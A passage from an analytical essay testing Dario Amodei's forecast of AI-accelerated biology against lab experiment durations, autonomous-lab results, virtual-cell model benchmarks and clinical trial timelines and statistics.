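A one-year delay hardly affects the ten-year forecast, but an eight-year delay would require a century of progress in the last two years. Projects already under way would keep producing results during the delay, but this would lower the required rate only slightly. With a five-year delay, for example, it would fall from 20 to 19 times the normal rate.

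The table also shows that Amodei's estimated tenfold speedup is slightly too low for his own forecast. If biology runs exactly ten times faster after a one-year delay, ten years bring 90 years of progress and five years bring 40. But he says "at least" tenfold, and the difference is small unless the delay is long.

### A thousand years in ten, or a hundred in one

A fixed delay at the start would explain why Amodei can imagine 1,000 years of progress in ten years but doubts 100 years of progress in one, although the average rate is the same. If biology made no progress in the first year and then moved 111 times faster than usual, it would still make about 1,000 years of progress in ten.

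But under that explanation, with progress at 111 times the old rate, the first century of progress would arrive less than two years after powerful AI, and another would follow every 11 months. Anyone who takes the thousand-year case seriously for this reason should also take seriously a compressed century that is over in two years. A longer delay would avoid this, but later progress would then have to be even faster. With a five-year delay, each century of progress would take six months.

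The two judgments are much harder to reconcile if each century of progress has its own chain of dependent experiments. Suppose a century of progress contains eight major discoveries, each of which requires the one before and takes at least six months. That century then takes at least four years, so Amodei is right that it won't fit into one. But ten such centuries take at least 40 years. More generally, if each century of progress takes more than a year and can't begin until the previous one is complete, a thousand years of progress can't fit into ten.

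Amodei could still be right if the chains became shorter as tools improved. If the first century of progress took two years and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten centuries of progress would take about nine years, and the last would take about three months, including all its experiments.

Of these possibilities, separate chains seem closest to how biology has worked. Nobody could have programmed Cas9 to cut DNA before learning which RNA molecules it needs, and many later gene therapies depend on that result. Some chains would overlap, since work on a later discovery can begin before all the earlier ones are complete. But the thousand-year case requires nearly all the waiting to happen only once, or to shrink very quickly.

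The main forecast is less demanding. If a century of progress requires eight discoveries in sequence and each takes six months, they would take four years, well within the forecast's ten. At 15 months each they would take the full ten years, and at 18 months they would take 12. The forecast therefore depends on how long the experiments behind each discovery take and on how many discoveries have to come in order, which nobody has measured.

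### How long laboratory work takes

Biologists know the second of these quantities fairly well for common kinds of work.

| Work | Typical time |
|---|---|
| One division of the bacterium *E. coli* | 20 minutes |
| One division of a human cell | about a day |
| Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells | up to a week |
| Growing a million human cells from one | about 20 days |
| Breeding one generation of mice | about 10 weeks |
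| Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer | about 3 years |
| Building a large X-ray laser | about 8 years |

The first three figures come from McCarty. The fourth follows from the second, since 20 doublings turn one cell into about a million. The X-ray laser is the European XFEL near Hamburg, which researchers use to study proteins, among other things. Construction began in 2009, and the first users arrived in 2017.

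A single round of work on cells therefore takes days or weeks, and dozens of rounds could fit into Amodei's window. But a study of ageing in mice takes about three years, because the longest-lived mice survive roughly that long, so three studies in sequence would take nine years. Doubling the human lifespan would probably require many rounds of work on ageing, so the length of these studies is a serious problem.

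Some of these times can fall, as they did with CRISPR. To produce mice with two altered genes, biologists used to cross two strains and then breed the offspring with one another. If they wanted to alter both copies of each gene, only about one in 16 of the second generation had the right combination, and it took around 20 weeks to get adults. In 2013, biologists showed that they could use CRISPR to alter several genes in one embryo, which can save a generation or more of breeding, although the mice grow no faster.

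Long projects also don't always have long latency. McCarty cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. Most of that time is probably due to limited throughput, since many microscopes could photograph different slices at the same time. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to develop technology that would do it for less than $100 million. If it succeeds, a funder could afford to run more machines at once and finish sooner.

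### McCarty's proposals for faster work on cells

McCarty begins with cloning, which means copying DNA and inserting it into cells, because nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires it. Biologists usually let *E. coli* copy the DNA as it grows. McCarty suggests giving the bacterium a smaller genome, which it could copy more quickly, or selecting for mutations that make it grow faster. Biologists could also switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find a way to clone DNA without living organisms.

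A colony large enough to work with takes roughly 25 doublings, which is a little over eight hours for *E. coli* and about four for *Vibrio*. A biologist who starts *Vibrio* in the morning can therefore use it the same afternoon instead of the next day. If cloning involves two or three such steps, the savings could add up to the day or two that McCarty hopes for.

The saving matters much less when cloning only prepares for something slower. If a week of cloning comes before six months of work with mice, eliminating it would shorten the project by less than 4%, which is Amdahl's law again. Biologists also can't always switch to a faster-growing organism. They can replace *E. coli* when they only need it to copy DNA, but someone studying how human neurons die can't use a salt-marsh bacterium instead.

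McCarty's other main proposal is to make experiments cheaper. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. A protein with 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 letters, which costs about $300. If the price fell another hundredfold, as McCarty would like, a laboratory could order 100 such genes for the same money. He also suggests centralised facilities that purify and test proteins automatically, and has proposed a device that would make proteins without synthetic DNA.

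Cheaper DNA mainly lets a laboratory test more designs at once, though this may also reduce the number of rounds it needs. McCarty argues that even a 10% improvement in a common method would be valuable, because it would save millions of hours across the more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States. He thinks biologists could make these improvements without AI, but probably faster with it.

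### What it takes to run more experiments at once

The number of experiments in progress equals the number that finish per year multiplied by the years each one takes. To finish 1,000 three-month experiments a year, a laboratory must keep 250 running at all times. To finish ten times as many experiments of the same length, it needs room, equipment and supplies for 2,500 at a time.

Suppose every copy in Amodei's country directs its own work, and a million of them each supervise one mouse study at a time, with 40 mice for six months. They would need 40 million mice at once and 80 million a year, roughly ten times the number of animals of all kinds that laboratories in the European Union use each year. At five mice to a cage and a dollar per cage per day, the housing alone would cost about $3 billion a year.

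A rich company or government could afford that, but somebody would first have to build space for eight million cages, while a large university might have tens of thousands. The studies would also need breeders, vets, technicians and people to review the ethics of each experiment. If only 1% of the copies worked with mice, the numbers would be manageable, but the other 99% would need something else to do. Copies that think 10 to 100 times faster than people could also each plan many more studies during the six months they waited for the result of one.

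DeBardeleben gives an imaginary example from materials science. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the schedule of the instrument needed to measure them has room for only two. Proposing another 10,000 compositions would not add instrument time, though better choices might make those two measurements more useful.

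Automation can reduce the need for staff but doesn't remove the need for supplies, which may become the main expense. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that suppliers often price laboratory kits for human users, who might run dozens of reactions in the time robots take to run thousands. At the robots' scale, the cost of the ingredients limits how many reactions can be run.

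### Laboratories that AI already runs

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested how much AI and robots can speed up this kind of work. They studied a method of making proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria, which avoids growing living cells for each test. The reaction mixture contains dozens of ingredients that affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict.

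In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed recipes for plates with 384 wells. Most plates held four copies of each of 78 recipes, with the remaining wells used for comparisons. Software rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients and kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours. The test protein is fluorescent, so the robots measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

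The team completed six rounds in six months. Counting follow-up work, it tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The $422 figure comes from testing the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates.

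The robots mainly increased throughput. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett's team, which set the previous record, had tested 1,231 recipes. Each round of the new study took a month on average. The last three rounds took two months in total, or about 20 days each, although most of the reactions finished in 20 hours.

Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days. Much of the remaining time was presumably spent running up to 146 plates per round through shared machines, buying ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and improving the materials. Some plates stayed in the incubator for 30 hours because the robots were in use. For this kind of problem, then, the biology needs far less time than even an automated laboratory takes, and better organisation could shorten each round a great deal.

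GPT-5's contribution is harder to measure. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and Jewett's paper on the previous record. The team had also just switched to a better DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. Jewett told *Nature* that the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper related chemicals before the team gave it his paper, and that substitution was central to his result. The team compared GPT-5's recipes with a published one, not with recipes that people or simpler software had designed for the same robots.

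People also chose the problem, wrote the programs that controlled the machines, and prepared and loaded the materials. When the team used one of its best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly on a standard test. The search was large but fairly narrow, with one easily measured goal and a reaction that takes less than a day.

A Chinese system called AutoDNA handles a wider range of work. It can make, copy and read DNA, and *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes how it changes its procedures according to which instruments are free. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports a 3.2-fold speedup when it ran several procedures at the same time. That gain probably came from keeping the instruments busy, since the chemical reactions would still take as long as before.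 When making DNA, it matched experts' yields. People only had to restock ingredients and service the hardware.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave an AI system more freedom to choose its own questions. The Brighter Side News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. The researchers selected some hypotheses involving five of the 16 amino acids, and robots did much of the testing. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian news report on the same system, says the robots grew the yeast for about 20 hours and tested each condition on ten separate cultures. People still mixed the starting solutions and carried some plates between machines.

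The Chalmers system didn't make yeast grow faster either, but it sometimes avoided unnecessary work. It kept a structured record of every hypothesis and result, so it could detect when an earlier experiment had effectively answered a new question. It also used failed predictions to choose what to test next. These are small examples of intelligence reducing the number of experimental rounds, which Amodei expects to happen on a much larger scale.

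All three systems work with liquids in standard containers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a highly integrated laboratory can still perform only a narrow range of physical operations, and that a language model doesn't remove the need for the engineering around it. DeBardeleben likewise expects automated laboratories to be most useful where researchers can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments.

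McCarty doubts that full automation will come soon, because biologists often struggle to repeat even common experiments. He quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cells' container and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily film without being told to look for one.

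### Would robots or nanotechnology remove the limit?

Some commenters on the LessWrong forum think Amodei greatly overstates these delays. One argued that powerful AI would probably develop nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) fairly quickly if it is physically possible, and that this would remove the limit on experiments. Even without nanotechnology, the commenter added, humanlike robots could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people.

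Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, similarly predicts that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years. They would do physical tasks that today's automated laboratories can't, and would let every laboratory operate day and night. A machine that people now use for 40 hours a week could then run about four times as long.

Whether robots also make an experiment finish ten times sooner depends on how much of its time goes to handling. A round like those in the Ginkgo study takes a month, of which 20 hours is reaction time. If robots and better organisation made everything else ten times faster, the round would take less than four days, about an eightfold improvement. But if a biologist spends one day preparing cells and 20 days growing them, making the preparation ten times faster would save less than a day out of 21. Robots that work overnight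 wouldn't speed up the growing, because cells and mice already grow through the night.

Enough robots could still run ten times as many slow experiments in parallel. If automated laboratories now did 1% of the world's biological experiments and their capacity doubled every year, they would need about ten years to reach ten times today's world total. If capacity doubled every six months, they would need about five. Robots that build other robots might grow that fast, but Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) notes that Ginkgo's founders set out to replace laboratory workers with robots nearly two decades ago, and people still load the company's machines.

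Nanotechnology is harder to judge because nobody has built the kind the commenter has in mind. Developing it would also take experiments, but many would involve chemistry and materials, so they wouldn't have to wait for animals to grow. It might then let biologists watch thousands of molecules inside a living cell at once and learn from one experiment what now takes ten. If it took three years to develop, biology would have to move about 14 times faster for the rest of the decade to complete a century of progress, which is not obviously impossible.

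Another commenter argued more generally that nobody can be confident a particular delay is unavoidable, because AI could put more thought into it than our whole civilisation has put into any subject. That is a good reason not to treat today's laboratory times as fixed. But a chain of experiments speeds up tenfold only if researchers find ways around nearly all of its slow steps, and some of those steps are the processes they want to study. Faster robots and molecular machines would not make an untreated mouse grow old in a month. A drug against ageing would still take about three years to test in mice, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted lifespan.

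## Missing data and complexity

Faster laboratories help only if they produce observations that distinguish between competing explanations. The particle physicists in Amodei's example lack such observations.

### Theories that fit the same data

The rule for updating probabilities shows why thinking harder about the same measurements may not help. Once physicists have seen some data, the odds that theory A is right rather than theory B are

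new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

where P(data | A) is the probability of getting those data if A is true. If both theories make the data equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Physicists might then choose the more elegant theory. IAI's *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* describes how scientists have long treated simplicity and elegance as guides to truth. But supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner, struck many physicists as so elegant that they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners. The collider has found none so far, and versions of the theory with even heavier partners still fit the data.

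Existing data can sometimes settle a scientific question once someone thinks of the right theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the correct shift. A country of geniuses would presumably find more cases like this.

It could also choose better experiments. Suppose A predicts 100 events in some experiment, B predicts 110, and the measurement error is 10, so the predictions are only one standard error apart. If a cleverer physicist finds an experiment with the same error where A predicts 100 and B predicts 150, one run separates them by five standard errors. The first experiment would need 25 runs to do as well, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Good judgement saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to run the better experiment,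 and in particle physics that may require a bigger collider.

Biologists face a similar problem, though their equipment is cheaper. If genes A and B tend to be active in the same cells, A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may control both. Measurements of a million undisturbed cells can fit all three explanations. If a biologist switches off A and B's activity falls, A probably influences B. If it doesn't fall, switching off B can help decide between the other two.

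Amodei thinks the quality of biological data is a bigger problem than the quantity. He wants measurements that isolate one effect from "the other 10,000 confounding things that are going on", or that come from deliberately changing something in the cell.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Even excellent data lose their value quickly in a chaotic system. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast remains useful until

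t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Making the starting measurement a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14/λ, to this horizon. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, so the improvement adds about 40 days. The next millionfold improvement adds only another 40 days. In real weather the gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in whole storms.

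How much this limit matters depends on λ. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors take roughly 5 million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Averages can also be predictable when details aren't. Forecasters can't predict the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next July, but they can predict that July will be warmer on average than January.

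### Whether cells are chaotic

Biologists often can't predict the results of simple experiments. McCarty's example is moving a gene from a plant into *E. coli*. Biologists have to try it to find out whether the bacterium will make a working protein from the gene.

If chaos were the main reason, small differences between two liver cells would grow until the cells had little in common. But liver cells remain liver cells for years, and identical twins still look alike after trillions of cell divisions. Cells seem to correct many disturbances, which corresponds to a negative λ, where errors shrink. McCarty explains that when biologists delete a gene, other proteins often do its job instead. About 60% of mice without a major gene called Akt1 survive and appear normal, but the other 40% die as newborns. Some processes within cells may well be chaotic even if the whole cell is not.

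Chance is a more certain problem. A cell may contain only ten copies of some molecule, and if they come and go independently, the number will typically vary by about three (√10), or roughly 30%. With 10,000 copies, it varies by about 1%. Biologists could not predict the timing of each random event with any practical instrument. But across 1,000 cells, the uncertainty in the average falls from 30% to 1%, and for most drugs the average response matters more than any single cell's. Cancer is an exception, because one cell with a chance mutation can survive treatment and regrow the tumour.

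Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from poor measurement. RNA shows which of a cell's genes are active, but the usual way to read it destroys the cell, so biologists can't observe the same cell before and after a treatment. Newer methods leave the cell alive. McCarty describes one from Michael Elowitz's group at Caltech, in which engineered cells release RNA in protective particles that biologists can collect. Another, Live-seq, draws out as little as a trillionth of a litre of a cell's contents.

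In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, says the data he most wants are maps of every human protein in a tumour sample. He doubts that anyone can make such maps today at a useful scale. Amodei had a similar problem as a scientist. The protein data he collected didn't show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from.

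Poor measurement seems to be the main problem, and if it is, better tools would help a great deal. Biologists can estimate how much of a result is due to chance by running an experiment twice. A good enough model could in principle predict whatever the two runs have in common, but the differences between them limit its accuracy.

### Cutting through, and what AlphaFold needed

Amodei argues that the best discoveries are powerful because they "cut through" complexity and missing data. With CRISPR, a biologist can switch off a gene and see what happens without understanding the rest of the cell. Vaccine makers likewise don't have to predict what each immune cell will do.

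This works best against diseases with a convenient weak point, which Mahajan calls a knob. Bacteria contain machinery that human cells lack, and some antibiotics block it. Cancer cells share most of their machinery with healthy cells, and they can evolve resistance to a drug that attacks one of the few differences. HIV is a mixed case, since drugs can easily stop it from infecting new cells but can't remove the virus hidden in cells it has already infected. More intelligence might help find knobs that people have missed, but some diseases may not have one.

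Biologists using CRISPR also have to work out which gene to change. They can try each of about 20,000 human genes in turn, but those genes form about 200 million pairs, and many diseases involve several genes at once.

Amodei's proof of principle is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A chain of amino acids could fold in far too many ways for a computer to try them all, and researchers had spent decades simulating the physics with limited success. In a blind test in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

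AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, mostly with X-rays, and added to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It also compares versions of a protein from many species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

AlphaFold therefore supports the half of Amodei's reply about complexity, because it predicts protein shapes without simulating every step of folding. It doesn't support the half about missing data, since experimenters had spent half a century collecting the data it needed. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?*, an essay based on a 2026 talk, notes that AlphaFold is one of a handful of such models. Few other biological questions have a large archive of precise answers in one format.

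AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's stable shape, and is much less informative about how the protein moves, how a small mutation affects it or what it does in a living cell. Many proteins have regions with no fixed shape to predict. Later versions can predict how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules, but a drug that fits its target may still fail to treat the disease.

The same pattern appears in tools built on AlphaFold. Mahajan recalls that protein designers used to generate hundreds of thousands of random short proteins, fold each one with the target in AlphaFold and keep those with the best confidence scores. The program BindCraft greatly reduced that work. He considers it transformative for well-studied targets but accepts that it may do worse on proteins that nobody has characterised in experiments.

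### Models of cells against simple baselines

Many biologists now hope to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts what a cell will do when they alter a gene or add a drug. The data come mostly from Perturb-seq, a method in which they alter one or two genes in each of many cells and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes.

A model is useful only if it beats much simpler guesses. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, including scGPT and GEARS. For one dataset, researchers had made 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes more active in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The simple guess was to add the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic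 scale. If one gene doubles a third gene's activity and the other triples it, the guess is that the two together multiply it by six. All seven models had larger errors than this simple guess.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict surprises, where the two genes together do something different from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. No model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

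They also tested the models on genes that were never altered in the training data, using three more datasets. None of the models consistently beat simply predicting the average of all the changes in the training data, or a linear model that describes each gene and each alteration with ten numbers. The best predictions came from a linear model that had been trained on experiments on another type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little, as one would expect if researchers can't tell from such data which gene controls which.

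Averages are hard to beat partly because cells react to many different alterations in the same way, for example with a general stress response. *Systema*, a study of ten datasets, found that simple averages did about as well as three established models.

The non-profit Arc Institute organised a larger test in 2025. It altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells and asked competitors to predict the results for genes it had held back. More than 1,200 teams took part. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not consistently beat simple baselines on every measure, and almost all were worse than the baseline at predicting the activity of each gene. The winning team gave its neural network simple statistics from the training data, because AI alone hadn't reliably beaten those statistics.

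But a model that predicts exact levels badly can still be useful. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), one model scored 0.962 out of 1 at keeping the effects of different alterations distinct, although its error across all genes was larger than that of a simple average. A biologist choosing genes to study might still prefer the model to the average.

The scoring can also go wrong. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tests copy a single prediction many times and treat the copies as separate cells, which makes tiny effects look statistically significant. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic can be more than seven times too large. In the paper's comparison of eight methods on six datasets, which was designed to reduce this problem, a random forest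 did best, ahead of the linear model and the more elaborate neural networks. A random forest is a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, and this one used a database of what biologists already know about each gene.

### Newer results

Some models have since done better. *PerturbDiff* (2026) presents a deep-learning model that led on nearly all of 12 measures for two large datasets, one of immune cells from blood and one of cancer cells treated with drugs. It came second on a smaller dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also taken data from. Simple methods that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. This suggests that earlier tests may have been too small to show what deep learning can do.

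The strongest reversal came in December 2026, when Google DeepMind released CellGemma. It predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average response, so it doesn't have to relearn the average. MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 564 million cells, then on ten experimental datasets covering 15,905 alterations or treatments across 235 cell lines. In 32 tests on unfamiliar cells, donors and types of drug, it captured 49% of the obtainable signal, compared with 33% for a simple average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. "Obtainable" presumably excludes random variation. If so, CellGemma still misses about half of what a model could predict, and predictions about cells are far from the limit set by noise.

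These are the company's own results. A direct comparison with the best linear methods would be more informative than one with an average, because a linear method described in *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), from the month before, beat the models scGPT, GEARS and Arc Institute's State in unfamiliar cell lines. The method separates each effect into one part specific to the cell line and one shared by all cell lines. *VCBench* (2026) likewise found that nine models generalised poorly to new genes and drugs, and that simple reference models remained competitive.

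Arc Institute made the task harder for its second competition. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines they had seen only in their normal state, according to the institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). They could train on any data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. The score combines several measures, so it doesn't mean the model was right 44% of the time. According to the article's headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers.

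Illumina credits both a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina sells sequencing equipment, so it has a reason to emphasize data, but the earlier finding that models learn most from altered cells also supports the view that the data mattered.

### Which experiments a model could replace

The most realistic use for these models is to decide which experiments to run. Suppose 100 drugs in a library of 10,000 have some desired effect on a cell. Testing 500 at random would find about five of them. If a model's top 500 included 30 of the effective drugs, finding that many at random would take about 3,000 tests, so the model would save five-sixths of the work even if it were wrong about most drugs.

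CellGemma has had one trial of this kind. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* says the model helped identify drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to CAR-T therapy, and that the company's academic partners confirmed the effect in the laboratory. Such models could be even more useful for rare or diseased cells that don't survive well in a dish, since biologists can't easily run large experiments on them.

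A model must be much more accurate to replace whole rounds of experiments than to reduce the number of experiments in each round. Suppose a project has six steps and each depends on the one before. A model that is right 70% of the time at each step gets all six right only 12% of the time, so biologists would have to check its predictions in the laboratory every step or two. At 95% accuracy, it gets all six right 74% of the time, and they could reasonably simulate all six steps and test only the final result. Today's models save many parallel experiments, but probably not many consecutive ones.

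A model of gene activity also can't replace tests of things its data leave out, such as how a drug affects the liver over several months. Sometimes nobody knows that anything is missing. McCarty mentions glycoRNAs, sugar-coated RNA molecules that biologists discovered only a few years ago because their usual methods for studying RNA filtered them out. A model trained on data from those methods would have had no information about glycoRNAs.

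It is uncertain how much more data the models need, and Mahajan doubts that anyone can say in advance. But simple cases are easy to estimate. Altering each of 20,000 genes in 200 cell lines gives 4 million combinations, so a billion cells would provide 250 for each. Arc Institute used about 1,000 cells per gene in its 2025 test, and at that rate the same combinations would require 4 billion cells. Testing every pair of genes in just one cell line, with 1,000 cells per pair, would take 200 billion. Even at a cent per cell, that would cost $2 billion, not including experiments that vary the timing or add a drug.

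If the leukaemia data are typical, biologists wouldn't need to test every pair, because adding the separate effects works for about 96% of measurements. A better model could direct experiments towards the other 4%, where today's models do worst. Albergotti expects biology to advance by industrialised trial and error, with computers finding patterns that people can't explain. If he is right, progress will depend heavily on how many cells laboratories can alter and measure.

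## Clinical trials, regulators and patients

Most of Amodei's medical predictions depend on treatments that researchers must test in people before doctors can use them. These tests now take about ten years, and most drugs fail them. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce drugs good enough to pass them in about a year.

### How long trials take and how often drugs fail

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In phase I they look for a safe dose, in phase II they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results. The trade group BIO and two data companies calculated average success rates for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

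| Stage | Typical number of people | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | none | 1.3 years | 91% |

Together the stages take 10.5 years on average, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase I win approval. Phase II eliminates the most drugs because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. At that average pace, a drug that entered phase I on the day powerful AI arrived would be approved six months after the end of Amodei's ten years.

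Trials are only the last stage between a discovery and a treatment. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) traced famous treatments back to their first description in the literature. The median gap from that description to the first highly cited clinical study was 24 years. Gene editing was faster. Biologists programmed Cas9 in a test tube in 2012, doctors gave a CRISPR therapy for inherited blood disorders to the first patient in 2019, and regulators approved it in late 2023. The 11 years from test tube to approval are still longer than Amodei's whole window.

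### Why a better drug needs a smaller trial

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy adds needless delay, but he attributes much of the slowness to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to find out whether it is worth taking. He argues that approval is much easier when something works really well. He thinks about a year per drug, with many drugs in trials at once and "a few tries" at each problem, would be fast enough for radical change in 5 to 10 years.

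The statistics largely support him. Researchers often express the strength of a drug as d, the difference between the average results of treated and untreated patients divided by the standard deviation among patients. A trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is about 400 per group for a weak drug with a d of 0.2, and about 25 for a strong one with a d of 0.8.

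Lecanemab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, is a weak drug in this sense. It is one of the first treatments to slow the disease, and UCSF's *Why Progress in Alzheimer’s Disease Treatment Has Taken 30 Years* (2023) describes the decades of failed trials that came before it. Over 18 months in its phase III trial, patients on placebo got worse by an average of 1.66 points on an 18-point scale and those on lecanemab by 1.21, an effect size (d) of about 0.2. Enrolling the trial's 1,795 patients took two years.

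If lecanemab had stopped the decline completely, the effect size d would have been about 0.7, and 32 patients per group would have been enough. At the same pace, researchers could have recruited them in less than a month. Alternatively, they could have measured patients after six months instead of 18. The difference between the groups would then have been about a third as large, but fewer than 300 patients per group should still have been enough. Recruitment and treatment together would have taken about 14 months instead of three and a half years.

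Some cancer drugs have already been approved after small or fast trials. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes the trial that led the FDA to approve the first CAR-T therapy in 2017, for a type of leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Only 10% to 20% of such patients used to survive for five years. In the trial, 82% of treated patients went into complete remission, so the researchers needed fewer than a hundred patients. Osimertinib, a pill for lung cancers with a particular mutation, went from its first patient in March 2013 to FDA approval in November 2015. This was exceptionally fast, but it took nearly three times as long as the year Amodei has in mind.

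### What a few tries would cost

Three consecutive attempts take three years if each lasts one year, but 21 years if each lasts seven, which is about the average for phases II and III together. So the forecast allows for several failures at Amodei's speed, but at today's speed only one attempt fits in ten years.

In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo explains that the first versions of CAR-T therapy, which researchers gave to patients in the mid-2000s, killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in people. Small trials, most with fewer than ten patients, showed that the engineered cells recognised the cancer but soon faded from the blood. Immunologists knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the first designs provided only one. When Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added the second signal, the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in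 patients and lasted for months. The group published the result in 2011 and called it unexpected.

Teslo takes this as evidence that discovery depends on trials, and the history supports her. But the need for a second signal was already well known, so a better designer might have skipped the first version and saved several years. The size of the effect would probably still have been a surprise.

Companies can also test many drugs at once. If each drug has an 8% chance of success and the drugs fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 81%. Alzheimer's researchers ran many trials at once, but a large share of the drugs targeted the same protein, amyloid, so their failures were far from independent.

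### Patel's question and Teslo's reply

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why AI companies don't buy far more computing power if they really expect a country of geniuses. Patel said that the geniuses could start their own companies if established firms wouldn't hire them, and that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point about trials in his essay, and that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

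Patel is roughly right about the failures. A 2016 count in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* covered drugs that failed in phase II or later between 2013 and 2015. Where companies gave a reason, about half the failures were due to lack of effect and about a quarter to safety.

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, responded the same month in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She attributes to Amodei a remark that trials might take one year. In the transcript, Patel said "suppose it takes a year", but Amodei's own essay gives the same figure, so her criticism still applies to him. She thinks he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is certain its drug works must still set up the study at hospitals, recruit patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials and wait for results.

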